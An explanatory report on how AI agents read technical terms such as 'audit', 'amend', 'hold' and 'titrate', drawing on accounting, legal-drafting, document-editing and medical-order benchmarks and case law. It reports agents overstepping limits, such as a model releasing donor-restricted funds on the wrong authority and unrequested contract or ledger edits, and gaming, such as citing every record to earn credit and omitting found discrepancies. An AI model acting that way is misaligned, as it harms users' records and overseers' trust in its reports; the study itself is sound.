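Gemini also cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries in which it chose the right account and amount. Firmer instructions about citation reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. The model seems to have had more trouble identifying the relevant documents than following instructions. An auditor would still reject these entries until someone found the right supporting documents.

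### What later models do

The newest general results come from Benchek and colleagues, who tested nine models in July 2026 on 160 tasks in ten simulated companies. The agents had spreadsheets, documents, email and accounting software. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and another model graded the final answers against it.

Claude Fable 5 did best on the 61 reconciliation tasks, meeting 59.4% of the criteria on average. GPT-5.6 Sol met 55.3% and Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.8%. Across tasks of all kinds, no model fully solved more than 2.6% in all eight attempts. These scores can't be compared directly with AccountingBench's 1% and 15%. Each task starts from a company at the end of a single month, so the test can't show whether errors still build up over a year. The researchers also chose companies whose tasks earlier models had done poorly on, which lowers the scores.

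A practice task shows how two matching records can both be wrong. A law firm had paid some costs on behalf of its clients and expected to be reimbursed, so it should have recorded those costs as assets. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the firm's list of these advances with its main ledger. It found a balance of zero in both and reported that they agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses, so the amount was missing from both records. The model had looked at the bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the money. It made nothing up and its arithmetic was correct, but it took the matching totals as proof that the costs were in the right place.

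Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models by main cause. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and tool misuse accounted for none. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of its final entry.

One of these reasoning errors comes close to overreach. Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use, after accepting a program director's report as the donor's written permission. The model apparently treated permission as necessary but was wrong about who could give it. An accountant would consider this much more serious than an addition error, although either can lose the model one point on a list of criteria.

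### Reporting errors that aren't there

An auditor who changes nothing can still do the job badly by raising false alarms. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell consistent financial statements from faulty ones, using statements from 43 large American companies. Each faulty version had one figure changed by between 0.5% and about 20%, for example so that net income no longer matched across two statements. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of statements and 62 faulty ones.

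Nine of the 14 models reported errors in at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all of them. Those seven also caught every planted error, but so would a program that always answered "faulty".

The models' sums were usually right. Given an extract from Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added up cash, inventory and money owed by customers, and got $18.2 billion. The extract gave total current assets of $35.0 billion, so the model reported an error. The missing $16.8 billion was other assets that the simplified extract didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 involved a real gap of this sort with a harmless explanation.

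The prompt probably made this worse by giving the models a list of simplified relationships to check, some of which hold only when every line item is present. The test also required a yes-or-no answer. A human auditor would ask for the missing lines and could decline to give an opinion without them. GPT-4.1 did something similar once, when it described Berkshire Hathaway's figures as "internally consistent within the level of detail given". An accountant uses similar wording after a review to limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

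Claude Sonnet 4 classified all 105 cases correctly, though stray decimals revealed some of the planted errors in statements otherwise reported in whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms. That is a good result for a 2025 model, but it comes from one prompt and only 43 clean statements.

False alarms cost money because someone has to investigate them. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) estimates the cost of false alarms and missed errors using simulated Brazilian companies with errors planted in their tax records. A missed error cost roughly what the company could expect to pay in fines and back taxes, and a false alarm cost 250 reais of professional time. With clean documents, the best agent's mistakes cost an average of 5,699 reais per company, while those of a fixed set of rules cost 108.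 With badly degraded scans, the averages were 5,986 reais for the agent and 4,937 for the rules, which is too close to tell which did better.

A later run on 60 companies added an agent's findings to those of the rules. The agent contributed nine more errors and 123 false alarms. At 250 reais each, the false alarms cost 30,750 reais, while catching the nine errors saved about 71,500. Adding the agent therefore saved money on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and it cost more for 45 of the 54 companies where the costs differed. Having the model transcribe the scanned pages and using the rules to check them worked better. The errors were artificial, and some of the rules were written after the researchers had seen the problem, so the comparison somewhat favors the rules.

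Theodoro and Theodoro also required agents to cite evidence for each finding, much as an auditor must. This rule had a loophole like the one in reconciliation. A simple program with no knowledge of the companies cited every record that might be relevant and got credit for 66 of 71 errors. When they allowed only one citation per finding, the program got credit for one error.

### Whether agents leave the records alone

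No published study seems to have tested whether an agent told to audit accounts leaves them unchanged. The designs of the existing studies mostly prevent them from answering the question. The agents in the Brazilian study could read records and flag problems but not alter anything. Panda's models received only text. In APEX-Accounting, the agents could write to the accounting software, but the tasks didn't include audits. The grader also received only the final message, so an agent would probably have lost no marks for posting an unrequested entry.

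One earlier benchmark rewards conduct that auditors avoid. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits an audit into five stages, the last of which is to rewrite the financial statements correctly. GPT-4 always correctly identified whether a statement contained an error, but it completed every stage in only 4.1% of the single-error cases. A model that reported the errors and left the corrections to management would have failed every time. The models produced a corrected copy and did not change a company's real books, which is closer to proposing a correction than to posting one. But Wang and colleagues write that auditors have to supply corrected versions, and a model trained to score well on the benchmark could learn that fixing the accounts is part of auditing them.

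The gap would be fairly easy to fill. An experimenter could give an agent an editable ledger containing an obvious error and ask for an audit. Any change to the ledger would appear in the log. Security audits are even simpler to test, because `npm audit` and `npm audit fix` are separate commands.

A company can give an auditing agent only tools that read records, so that it can't change the books whatever it takes "audit" to mean. Reconciliation is harder to protect this way because it can require new entries, such as a bank fee missing from the books. The agent can draft these entries and leave a person to post them. That person needs to check each one against the bank statement first, because a plug (an unsupported entry made to force a balance) would also make the totals agree.

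## Amend: one word with several meanings, and how courts choose between them

Accountants and programmers both use "audit" to mean an inspection that doesn't change the thing inspected, but the meaning of "amend" varies more between trades. It always means changing something that already exists, but what happens to the earlier version differs. A hospital that amends a patient's record keeps the old entry, while a programmer who amends a commit (a saved set of changes to code) replaces the original. An agent that picks the wrong meaning might destroy a record its user had to keep, or drop contract terms its user was relying on.

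### What an amendment leaves in place

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that companies amend contracts to deal with unforeseen problems or adjust responsibilities without signing a new one. The amendment is usually a short separate document that names the clauses it changes. Lawyers normally add a sentence confirming that all other terms continue in force. Readers then need both documents to know the current terms.

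An "amended and restated" agreement sets out the whole contract again with the changes included, and normally replaces the earlier text. The nearest general rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow although it doesn't bind them. One of its comments, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, describes superseding earlier terms as "the normal effect of an integrated agreement", which is a document that the parties adopt as the final statement of their terms.

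A complaint is the document that sets out the claims in a lawsuit. In US federal courts, an amended complaint replaces the original, much as a restated contract does. The law firm Freshfields describes a case in which pet owners sued pet food companies, and the companies moved the case to federal court because some of the claims relied on a federal food and drug law. Two years later, the owners amended their complaint to remove every reference to that law and asked to return to state court. A federal appeals court agreed, because the amendment had left the original complaint "without legal effect". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger*. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court rules a complaint with leftover state law claims* notes that other appeals courts had previously taken a different view and looked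 to the original complaint to decide whether a federal court could hear such a case.

American privacy rules treat medical records differently. When a hospital accepts a patient's correction, section 164.526(c), reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires it at a minimum to identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. The same section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to send the amendment to people the patient names as needing it. The old entry stays useful because a doctor may already have acted on it. If a chart listed a 60-kilogram patient as weighing 90 kilograms, a later reader may need the wrong figure to understand why the doses were so high.

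In Git, the version control program that most programmers use, the option `--amend` replaces the latest commit on the current branch with a new one. Git's manual adds that the new commit keeps the old author and starts from the old message. Even correcting a typo in the message produces a new commit with a new ID, as GitHub's *Changing a commit message* explains. Atlassian's *Rewriting history* advises programmers not to amend commits they have already made public, because a colleague may have built on the replaced version.

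| Setting | Status of the old version | What happens to anything the new text leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract amendment | Still in force, except where changed | It continues |
| Amended and restated agreement | Normally replaced | It normally drops out |
| Amended complaint | Normally has no legal effect | The plaintiff normally gives it up |
| Medical record | Stays, with the correction attached | It stays |
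| Git commit | Replaced on the branch | Files the programmer didn't touch carry over |

An agent asked to amend a document has to determine whether the new text must be complete and whether the old text must be kept. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to amend a complaint by adding a claim for unpaid overtime. If the agent drafts only the new claim, as it would for a contract amendment, and the lawyer files that draft, the client may lose every other claim in the case.

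### One changed clause in two kinds of document

A supplier sells flour to a chain of bakeries under a 2023 contract. Section 4 gives the bakeries 30 days to pay each invoice. Section 7 charges interest on any invoice still unpaid after 30 days. Section 9 originally limited the supplier's liability to $100,000, and a 2024 amendment raised the limit to $250,000. The supplier's manager now tells an agent to amend the contract so that the bakeries have 45 days to pay.

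For an ordinary amendment, the agent needs two sentences besides the names, date and signatures:

> In section 4, replace "30 days" with "45 days". All other terms of the agreement, as previously amended, continue in force.

If the manager asks for an amended and restated agreement, the agent has to write out the whole contract, with 45 days in section 4 and $250,000 in section 9.

An amendment, like a bug fix, has to leave everything outside the requested change as it was. In a contract, this means that the terms in force under every other clause stay the same. A drafting choice that meets this condition in one document can violate it in another.

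| What the agent does | In an amendment | In an amended and restated agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out section 9 | Correct: the $250,000 limit continues | Breaches the request: the limit probably disappears |
| Copies section 9 from the 2023 contract | Breaches the request: the limit falls to $100,000 | Breaches the request: the limit falls to $100,000 |
| Rewrites section 9 in plainer English | Breaches the request, even if the agent thinks the meaning is the same | Breaches the request, for the same reason |
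| Sets out every clause again | Goes beyond the request and leaves two full texts that may conflict | Required |

Section 7 is harder because if the agent changes only section 4, a bakery that pays on day 40 has paid on time but owes ten days' interest. The manager may have forgotten section 7, or may want to keep the interest as a reason to pay early. A court would try to give both clauses a reasonable effect, following section 203 of the Restatement. Under the same section, separately negotiated terms carry more weight than standard ones, so the court might apply the 45 days if section 7 came from a printed form. The supplier would rather avoid going to court, so the agent should draft the change to section 4, point out the conflict and offer a matching change to section 7.

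The bakeries also have to agree to any change. Lawyers usually send the other side a redline, a copy with every change marked, so that nobody signs a change they haven't noticed. An unrequested edit can do damage even if someone catches it, because the bakeries may think the supplier tried to slip it in.

### When a court gives a word its technical meaning

In these examples it was clear which document the manager wanted. Often it isn't clear what someone meant by a technical word, and courts have long had to settle arguments about it.

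Under Section 202 of the Restatement, a word with a generally prevailing meaning keeps that meaning, but a technical term takes its technical meaning when people use it in a transaction within its field. Either presumption gives way if the parties show a different intention. According to the comments, people often misuse technical terms, so a party may prove that they used one loosely. The comments also recognize that a word can have several technical meanings, which is the problem with "amend".

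In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a restaurant lease requires the landlord to pay for electricity and the tenant to pay for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". In ordinary English, "fuel" doesn't include electricity, but if local restaurants use the word to include electricity for cooking, a court may read the lease that way and make the tenant pay for it. But suppose the lease also requires a tenant who installs a new electric range to fit a special meter and pay for the range's electricity. The parties would hardly need that clause if "fuel" already covered electric cooking, so it shows that they hadn't adopted the local usage.

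The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states have adopted with some variations. North Carolina's version of section 1-303 defines a usage of trade as a practice regular enough in a place, vocation or trade to justify "an expectation that it will be observed". This is less than the near-complete conformity that Lewis's theory of convention requires. Whoever relies on a usage has to prove that it exists. The usage can then affect the meaning of an agreement if the parties work in that trade, or if they know or should know about it.

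Courts also look at how the same two parties have behaved. New York's version of the section, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), recognizes a "course of performance" when a contract calls for repeated performance and one party keeps accepting what the other does, knowing about it and having a chance to object. A "course of dealing" is similar but comes from the parties' earlier transactions. Section 203 of the Restatement gives express terms the most weight, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and finally usage of trade. A trade's habits therefore matter least when the parties have written or done something that points elsewhere. New York's courts tend to stay close to the written text, while California's are more willing to consider this background.

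The U.S. Supreme Court applied a related idea to criminal law in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap, thinking the Air Force had abandoned them. The law against stealing government property didn't mention criminal intent, so the government argued it didn't have to prove any. The Court disagreed, because Congress had borrowed words such as "steal" from older law, in which theft required intent. When Congress borrows a term of art, the Court reasoned, it presumably adopts the "cluster of ideas" attached to the word unless it says otherwise.

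In a footnote, the Court cited a case about boys who took a government car for a joyride and meant to bring it back. The judge dismissed the charge because stealing implied an intent to keep the property, even though the statute did not say so.

The Court treated silence differently when the offence was newly created. It had earlier allowed a conviction under a narcotics law without proof of intent, and it explained that a new offence had no older definition to fill the gap. A similar distinction seems sensible for instructions to agents. Settled law defines much of what "amend the complaint" means. If a company's staff invented "soft-amend" last month, an agent can infer very little from what they left out and should ask what the term means.

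### Horse meat and frozen chicken

In March 1930, a Seattle company agreed to buy 350 tons of horse meat scraps from a seller in Portland for $50 a ton. The contract required "minimum 50% protein" and gave the buyer a discount of $5 a ton on any scraps that tested below 50%. About 140 tons tested between 49.53% and 49.96%. The buyer took the $700 discount on those tons, and the seller sued.

In *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc* (1932), the seller claimed that everyone in the trade treated 49.5% as 50%. The Oregon Supreme Court had to take this as true because the buyer had asked for judgment before any evidence was heard. Both parties were in the business and, on the seller's account, both knew the usage. The court ruled that the seller could rely on it, even though "50%" looks clear. It cited other numbers that trades had redefined. Lumber dealers had counted 2,500 shingles as 4,000 because they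 treated two packs of a certain size as a thousand. In an English case, a local "thousand" of rabbits meant 100 dozen, or 1,200, so the buyer of 19,200 rabbits paid for 16,000.

The buyer's best argument was that the word "minimum" ruled out rounding. The court answered that traders who want the plain meaning of a trade term would be expected to say so, since otherwise the ordinary sense of the words would override every trade usage. It quoted another judge's remark that tradesmen write "on top of a mass of habits or usages".

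The case then went to trial, where the seller had to prove the usage. It returned to the same court, which again ruled for the seller in *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co* (1934). A chemist had testified that nobody could measure protein more closely than six-tenths of one per cent, so a tolerance of half a per cent made practical sense. The buyer's manager had written a letter conceding that the seller would be "absolutely right" if the contract had called for "50% protein", but insisting that he had added "minimum" and meant it literally.

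The rule fits this case well because even the buyer accepted that the usage existed. The result is harder to defend if the manager really chose "minimum" to exclude that usage, though he claimed this only after the argument began. An agent probably shouldn't apply usage as strictly as the Oregon court did. If a user asks for an amendment that changes "only section 4, and I mean only", the agent should change only that section, even if most lawyers would also adjust section 7.

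The rule works less well when the trade itself is divided. In 1957 a Swiss company ordered frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York seller. The larger birds turned out to be old ones, suitable for stewing, and the buyer had wanted young ones to broil and fry. The buyer argued that the trade used "chicken" only for young birds. Judge Henry Friendly heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, as *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), and the evidence pointed in several directions:

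- One of the buyer's witnesses said that on hearing "chicken" he would "definitely understand a broiler", but he wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted one.
- A witness for the seller said that chicken was "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey".
- The contract asked for a government grade, and the Department of Agriculture's rules listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken.
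- The buyer offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds. Young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the seller got stewing birds for 30.

Friendly gave the first witness's testimony less weight because it didn't match the witness's own conduct. The same caution applies to surveys that ask professionals what a word means. If lawyers claim that "amend" never permits tidying other clauses but regularly tidy them anyway, their answers are weak evidence of a usage.

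The seller was also new to the poultry trade. The buyer therefore had to show that the seller knew the usage, or that the usage was so well known that a court could infer it, and it showed neither. Under Putnam's account of meaning, a newcomer's words mean what experts mean by them, so the seller's inexperience would have helped it less. A company that is new to only one side of a trade may get no such allowance. In *Sunset-Sternau Food Co v. American Almond Products Co*, as reported by OpenJurist, a company had bought apricot kernels for years but had never sold them, and the court presumed that it knew the trade's general customs.

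Friendly decided only that the buyer, who had the burden of proof, hadn't established the narrower meaning of "chicken," not that the word always includes stewing birds.

### Borrowing the courts' questions

An agent that receives the word "amend" could work through much the same questions.

An agent can judge whether a trade's meaning of "amend" applies by checking whether the user and the task belong to that trade. The task is usually the better guide. A lawyer who asks an agent to amend the last commit almost certainly wants Git's sense of the word, because "commit" here is a Git term.

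The agent should consider whether the user had reason to know the usage. A litigator knows that an amended complaint has to be complete. Someone suing a landlord without a lawyer may not, and may ask the agent just to "add the bit about the broken heating". The agent should still produce a complete complaint, because the court will apply its rule whatever the user knows, but it should explain why the document is so long. For a document that only the user will read, the user's meaning matters more.

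A user's wording may override the usual professional meaning of "amend." A user who writes "Amend the agreement and send me a clean full copy" is asking for more than a two-sentence amendment, but not clearly for an amended and restated agreement, since they may want the copy only for reference. The agent could draft the short amendment for signature and supply a separate full text marked as unofficial.

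The context may point to another meaning, and previous work for the same user is useful evidence. If the last three amendments to a contract were short documents and the user accepted them all, the fourth should probably be short too. The rule on course of performance requires that the other party knew about the conduct and could have objected, so files that the user never opened shouldn't count. The Restatement's comments also exclude conduct on a single occasion.

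Sometimes the context fits more than one meaning. A programmer at a hospital, whose agent can reach both the code and the patient database, might work on both all morning and then type "amend yesterday's entry". If the agent wrongly applies Git's meaning to a patient record, it may overwrite something the hospital must keep, whereas wrongly applying the medical meaning to the code only leaves an extra commit that the programmer can tidy up in a few seconds. The agent should ask what the programmer means and keep the original if nobody answers.

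Courts can't do this because they hear about the problem after the chicken has arrived, when somebody has to bear the loss. Friendly's use of the burden of proof made sense for deciding who would bear it, but it would be a bad rule for an agent. The buyer lost because it had sued and couldn't prove the narrower meaning, which gives an agent no reason to prefer the broader meaning of a word.

### How models read legal wording

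Some American judges have asked chatbots what words mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes federal opinions that report chatbots' answers about "landscaping" and "physically restrained". The landscaping case was about whether an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Supporters hope that models have learned how ordinary people use words by training on huge amounts of text. *Prompting from the bench* argues that this training isn't enough, and cites evidence that models' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

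*Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones and agree with human judgments to some degree, but still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no. Both works are about ordinary meaning, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can tell when a technical meaning should replace the ordinary one, as an agent must with "amend".

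Average accuracy can also hide a lot of inconsistency. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested ten models on questions about contracts, using several versions of the same request. Between two of the versions, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers. Eight changes corrected a mistake and seven introduced one, so its number of correct answers rose by only one. Corrections and new mistakes occurred together in 22 of the 30 comparisons between versions.

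The wording of the request didn't cause all of these changes. Another small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed nine answers across six questions, but its answers to those six questions also varied when the wording stayed the same. Random variation is itself a problem for a company with hundreds of similar contracts. An agent might interpret the same termination clause differently from one day to the next, and its overall accuracy score would still look fine.

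Models seem to respond more to changes of substance than to changes of wording. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 13 models Thai legal questions with either the law in force at the time or the current text. The researchers labelled 759 questions about sections that lawmakers had since amended. On the 428 where the amendment changed the relevant rule, the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points (answers that agreed with the court averaged about 5). On the 331 where only the wording changed, the current text made no difference, even if the rewording was extensive.

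Even rule changes smaller than the median edit lowered scores by 0.21 points, while larger ones lowered them by 0.54. Edit distance, which Zhu and colleagues used to measure unnecessary changes to code, is therefore an incomplete guide for legal drafting. For example, replacing "may" with "shall" can turn a choice into a duty.

### Unrequested changes and damaged documents

A model may understand a clause and still change it unnecessarily. The closest evidence on contracts comes from *RCBSF* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system that finds and rewrites risky clauses. Its measure of "hallucination" counts cases where the rewriting agent changed a clause that wasn't risky. The agent's instructions normally include anchor text, a passage from the contract that shows where the edit belongs. In a test without this passage, the agent often changed unrelated clauses with similar keywords.

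An agent told to change "30 days" to "45 days" in the flour contract could make this mistake by also changing the phrase in section 7 or in a clause that requires 30 days' notice to cancel. Quoting the sentence to be changed should help. However, the measure counts every edit to a safe clause as an error, even one that another change made necessary, so a high count wouldn't always mean careless editing.

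Damage also builds up when people hand the same document to a model many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with 19 models and documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers and recipes. They paired each editing task with a second task that reversed it. In one pair, the model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger. If s is the original document and ŝₖ is what remains after k edits, the score is

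similarity(s, ŝₖ),

where 100% means that nothing of substance has changed. The researchers wrote a separate similarity measure for each domain. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 costs a lot, while writing it as 0.2 kilograms costs nothing.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one severe loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
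| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

On average, these three models lost about a quarter of the content over 20 edits, and all 19 models lost about half. Models got through many rounds almost perfectly and then lost a lot at once, rather than losing the same proportion each time, which for Opus 4.6 would have been about 1.6% per edit. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least ten points in one round trip as a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total damage. A lawyer who finds the first few edits flawless therefore can't assume that the later ones will be.

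The weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest ones mostly corrupted it. Corruption is probably worse in a contract, because someone may notice a missing liability clause, but a limit changed from $250,000 to $25,000 would still look normal.

Scores also fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The longer documents were roughly 7,500 words, an ordinary length for a commercial contract. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

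Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by about six points on average. Such tools let an agent replace two words in a file without retyping the rest, but the models tended to retype files more than they used code. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT-4.1. The harness was basic, and the tasks couldn't be finished with a simple script, so this isn't evidence against using search-and-replace to change a payment period.

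These results overstate the risk of a typical amendment. The researchers chose edits that required reworking a whole document, and found that splitting, merging and reclassifying material was harder than making local changes. The test is closer to repeatedly restating an agreement than to writing a two-sentence amendment. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o kept only 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%. Models released since then may well do better.

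An ordinary comparison program can catch most of this damage. For a restated agreement, it can confirm that every clause outside the requested change matches the old text exactly. *RevGuard* (2026) builds tests of this kind for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format, including checks that an editor leaves everything outside the permitted passage unchanged. But the program must start from the right text. If it compared the restated flour contract with the 2023 original, it would accept a liability limit of $100,000 and flag the correct one.

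## Hold, titrate and as needed: medical orders and their unstated limits

A nurse may read an order such as "hold warfarin" or "morphine as needed" hours after the doctor who wrote it has gone home, and has to know what it permits. Trained staff understand four common orders roughly as follows.

| Order | What it asks for | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | Stop giving the drug for now | Cancelling the drug for good |
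| As needed | Give the drug when the patient has the stated symptom | Giving it for another reason, or again too soon |
| Titrate | Adjust the dose in steps towards a target | Steps that are too large or too fast, or a dose above the maximum |
| Reconcile medications | Compare the patient's drug lists and resolve the differences | Changing a prescription without the prescriber |

Doctors constantly use the terms "hold", "titrate" and "as needed", but hospitals have learned that trained people can read them differently, and now require many orders to state their limits in full.

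### Hold: a pause that someone has to end

A hold pauses a drug order without completely deactivating it in the patient's chart, according to *Don't Let Held Meds Hold Up Patient Care* in Hospital Pharmacist's Letter. Doctors often hold warfarin, which slows blood clotting, before a procedure that could cause bleeding.

In a case published in 2000, a woman with an irregular heartbeat and a previous stroke was taking warfarin (Coumadin). Her doctor wrote "hold Coumadin" the day before a colonoscopy. The pharmacist discontinued the drug to keep it off the nurses' list, so that nobody would give it by accident. After the procedure, the doctor wrote "resume all meds". The pharmacist resumed the patient's other drugs but not the warfarin, because it was no longer an active order. Six days later, a clot caused another stroke.

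On the day of the colonoscopy, discontinuing warfarin had the same effect as holding it. The difference mattered only when the doctor tried to end the hold. An agent working in an electronic record could easily make the same mistake. FHIR, the standard format hospital systems use to exchange records, has separate statuses for prescriptions that are on hold and those that have stopped, and either status would keep the patient from getting warfarin that day.

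Many hospitals no longer accept an order that says only "hold". Community Health Network's *Medication Orders* (2024) requires a hold order to give a number of doses, a period or a condition, such as "hold warfarin until INR < 3" (INR measures how slowly blood clots). An order to resume must restate the drug, dose, route and frequency, so staff must query "resume pre-op meds" before acting on it.

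Alberta Health Services' *Use of Hold Orders in LTC* (2019), a guideline for long-term care homes in Calgary, strongly discourages hold orders in favour of stopping the drug. It accepts an order to hold the heart drug atenolol for seven doses and restart it on 9 January. It rejects "for 7 days, then reassess", which gives neither a restart date nor instructions for the reassessment.

Hospitals also differ on how a hold ends. Under Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *eStar update new option to hold active inpatient medications* (2023), only a provider's order can release a held drug. Niagara Health's *Medication Hold* tells staff to cancel or discontinue the drug if several doses are on hold and nobody knows when they should resume. The pharmacist in the warfarin case did much the same. Discontinuing a held drug can work where everyone knows that a new order has to follow, but an agent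 that learned one hospital's practice could do harm at the other.

### As needed: a reason and an interval

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits American hospitals, defines as-needed orders in the Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) as ones that staff act on when a specific symptom or indication occurs. Community Health Network's example is 4 mg of morphine every four hours as needed for severe pain, meaning a score of 7 to 10. A nurse may give a dose at time t only if

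pain(t) ≥ 7 and t − (time of the last dose) ≥ 4 hours.

If the patient reports a pain score of 8 at nine o'clock, the nurse can give the morphine. If the score is 8 again at eleven, it is too early for another dose. At one o'clock enough time has passed, but if the score has fallen to 5, the order does not allow a dose. The nurse can ask the doctor for a different order in either case.

The order states the score and the interval, but "as needed" still matters. If an agent copied the order into a schedule and dropped that phrase, the patient would get morphine every four hours, or 24 mg a day, even while comfortable.

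Doctors sometimes give the nurse more discretion by writing a range, such as one to two milligrams every four to six hours. Community Health Network prohibits range orders and converts them to the lowest dose at the shortest interval, in this case one milligram every four hours. The University of Toledo Medical Center allows them if the order has clear instructions for each dose. The Joint Commission lists range orders among the common types of order, so the ban is one network's choice, not part of the term's meaning.

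### Titrate: one order in full

To titrate a drug is to adjust its dose in response to the patient's condition. The invitation to the *Medication Titration Research Survey*, a study of critical care nurses, gives an example of how doctors used to write such orders: "Titrate dopamine to maintain SBP>90". The nurse had to keep the patient's systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, above 90. The order specified only the drug and the target, so the nurse had to decide everything else about the dosing.

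The Joint Commission's *Medication Administration* guidance has a fuller example. The nurse starts the drug at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and changes the rate by 5 every five minutes until the patient reaches the target, with a maximum rate of 60.

| Part of the order | Value in the example | What can happen if it's missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rate | 10 | Two nurses start the same patient at different doses |
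| Size of step | 5 | One large increase overshoots the target |
| Interval | 5 minutes | The nurse raises the rate before the last change has taken effect |
| Maximum | 60 | The rate keeps rising although the drug isn't working |
| Target | A score on a sedation scale | Nobody knows when to stop |

A complete order also names the drug and the route, such as into a vein. If the patient hasn't reached the target, the rate after k increases is

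r(k) = 10 + 5k, for k from 0 to 10.

A patient who weighs 70 kilograms starts at 700 micrograms a minute, or 42 milligrams an hour. If the drug works at 25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the nurse reaches that rate in three steps over 15 minutes. If it doesn't work, the rate reaches the maximum of 60 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 252 milligrams an hour, after ten steps over 50 minutes. The nurse then has to call the prescriber, who can reassess the patient and change the limits. An agent that raised the maximum itself would be pursuing the right goal but exceeding its authority.

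The example's target, "RASS =3", appears to be an error. The Richmond Agitation–Sedation Scale runs from −5, for a patient who can't be roused, to +4, for one who is combative. A score of +3 describes someone very agitated, who may be pulling out tubes, while −3 means moderate sedation. If the drug is a sedative, the target is almost certainly −3. A nurse would probably see this at once, but an agent that took the number literally might stop increasing the sedative while the patient was still pulling at a breathing tube. The Joint Commission offers the example only as an illustration, but it shows that someone filling in or reading these fields still needs to know what the titration is for.

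The survey invitation reproduces the example but replaces "titrate by" with "increase by". Taken literally, that version doesn't authorise the nurse to lower the rate if the patient becomes too drowsy. At Toledo, nurses titrating certain drugs in critical care must use the lowest dose that achieves the target, so they need to be able to lower the dose as well as raise it.

Knowing the word "titrate" isn't enough to supply the numbers, because they depend on the drug. *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock* describes a guideline for vasopressin, which raises blood pressure. Staff start it at 0.01 units a minute when the patient already needs a high dose of another drug, wait 15 to 20 minutes between increases of 0.01, and go no higher than 0.03. The dose doesn't depend on body weight. Someone who used the five-minute steps from the earlier example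 would reach the maximum before seeing whether the first dose had worked.

### Why accreditors wanted more than the word

The Joint Commission tightened its titration rules in 2017. A hospital that allows titration orders must have a written policy requiring each part described above. This requirement remained after a large reorganisation of the standards took effect in January 2026, though many other rules lost their separate entries.

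The Joint Commission's guidance aims, among other things, to make practice consistent among nurses and to keep them from making dosing decisions outside their scope of practice, meaning the work their licence permits. The first aim concerns ambiguity, because a short order leaves the prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse to fill the gaps separately. American Nurse (2022) identifies all three as having critical roles in a titration. The second aim concerns authority, because even an experienced nurse who always chose a sensible dose would be making a decision that may belong to the prescriber.

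Countries divide that authority differently. The review *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* found no consensus on whether nurses may titrate these drugs, which affect blood pressure. It cites opinions from two regional nursing councils in Brazil that nurses may not, though one said they could help doctors decide. An agent therefore can't tell from the word "titrate" alone whether an order gives a nurse that authority.

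Many American nurses thought the 2017 rules went too far. In a survey of 781 critical care nurses, 80% said the rules delayed care, and 70% said they had departed from an order so that they could meet a patient's needs. A third said they had been unable to comply with titration orders. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and the survey recorded their reports rather than patient outcomes. But the problem is plausible, because if a patient's blood pressure collapses, a nurse limited to small steps every five minutes must wait, call a doctor or break the order. Davidson, Chechel and colleagues concluded in *Thematic Analysis of Nurses' Experiences* (2021) that the rules themselves caused harm, partly by creating moral dilemmas and risks to patients.

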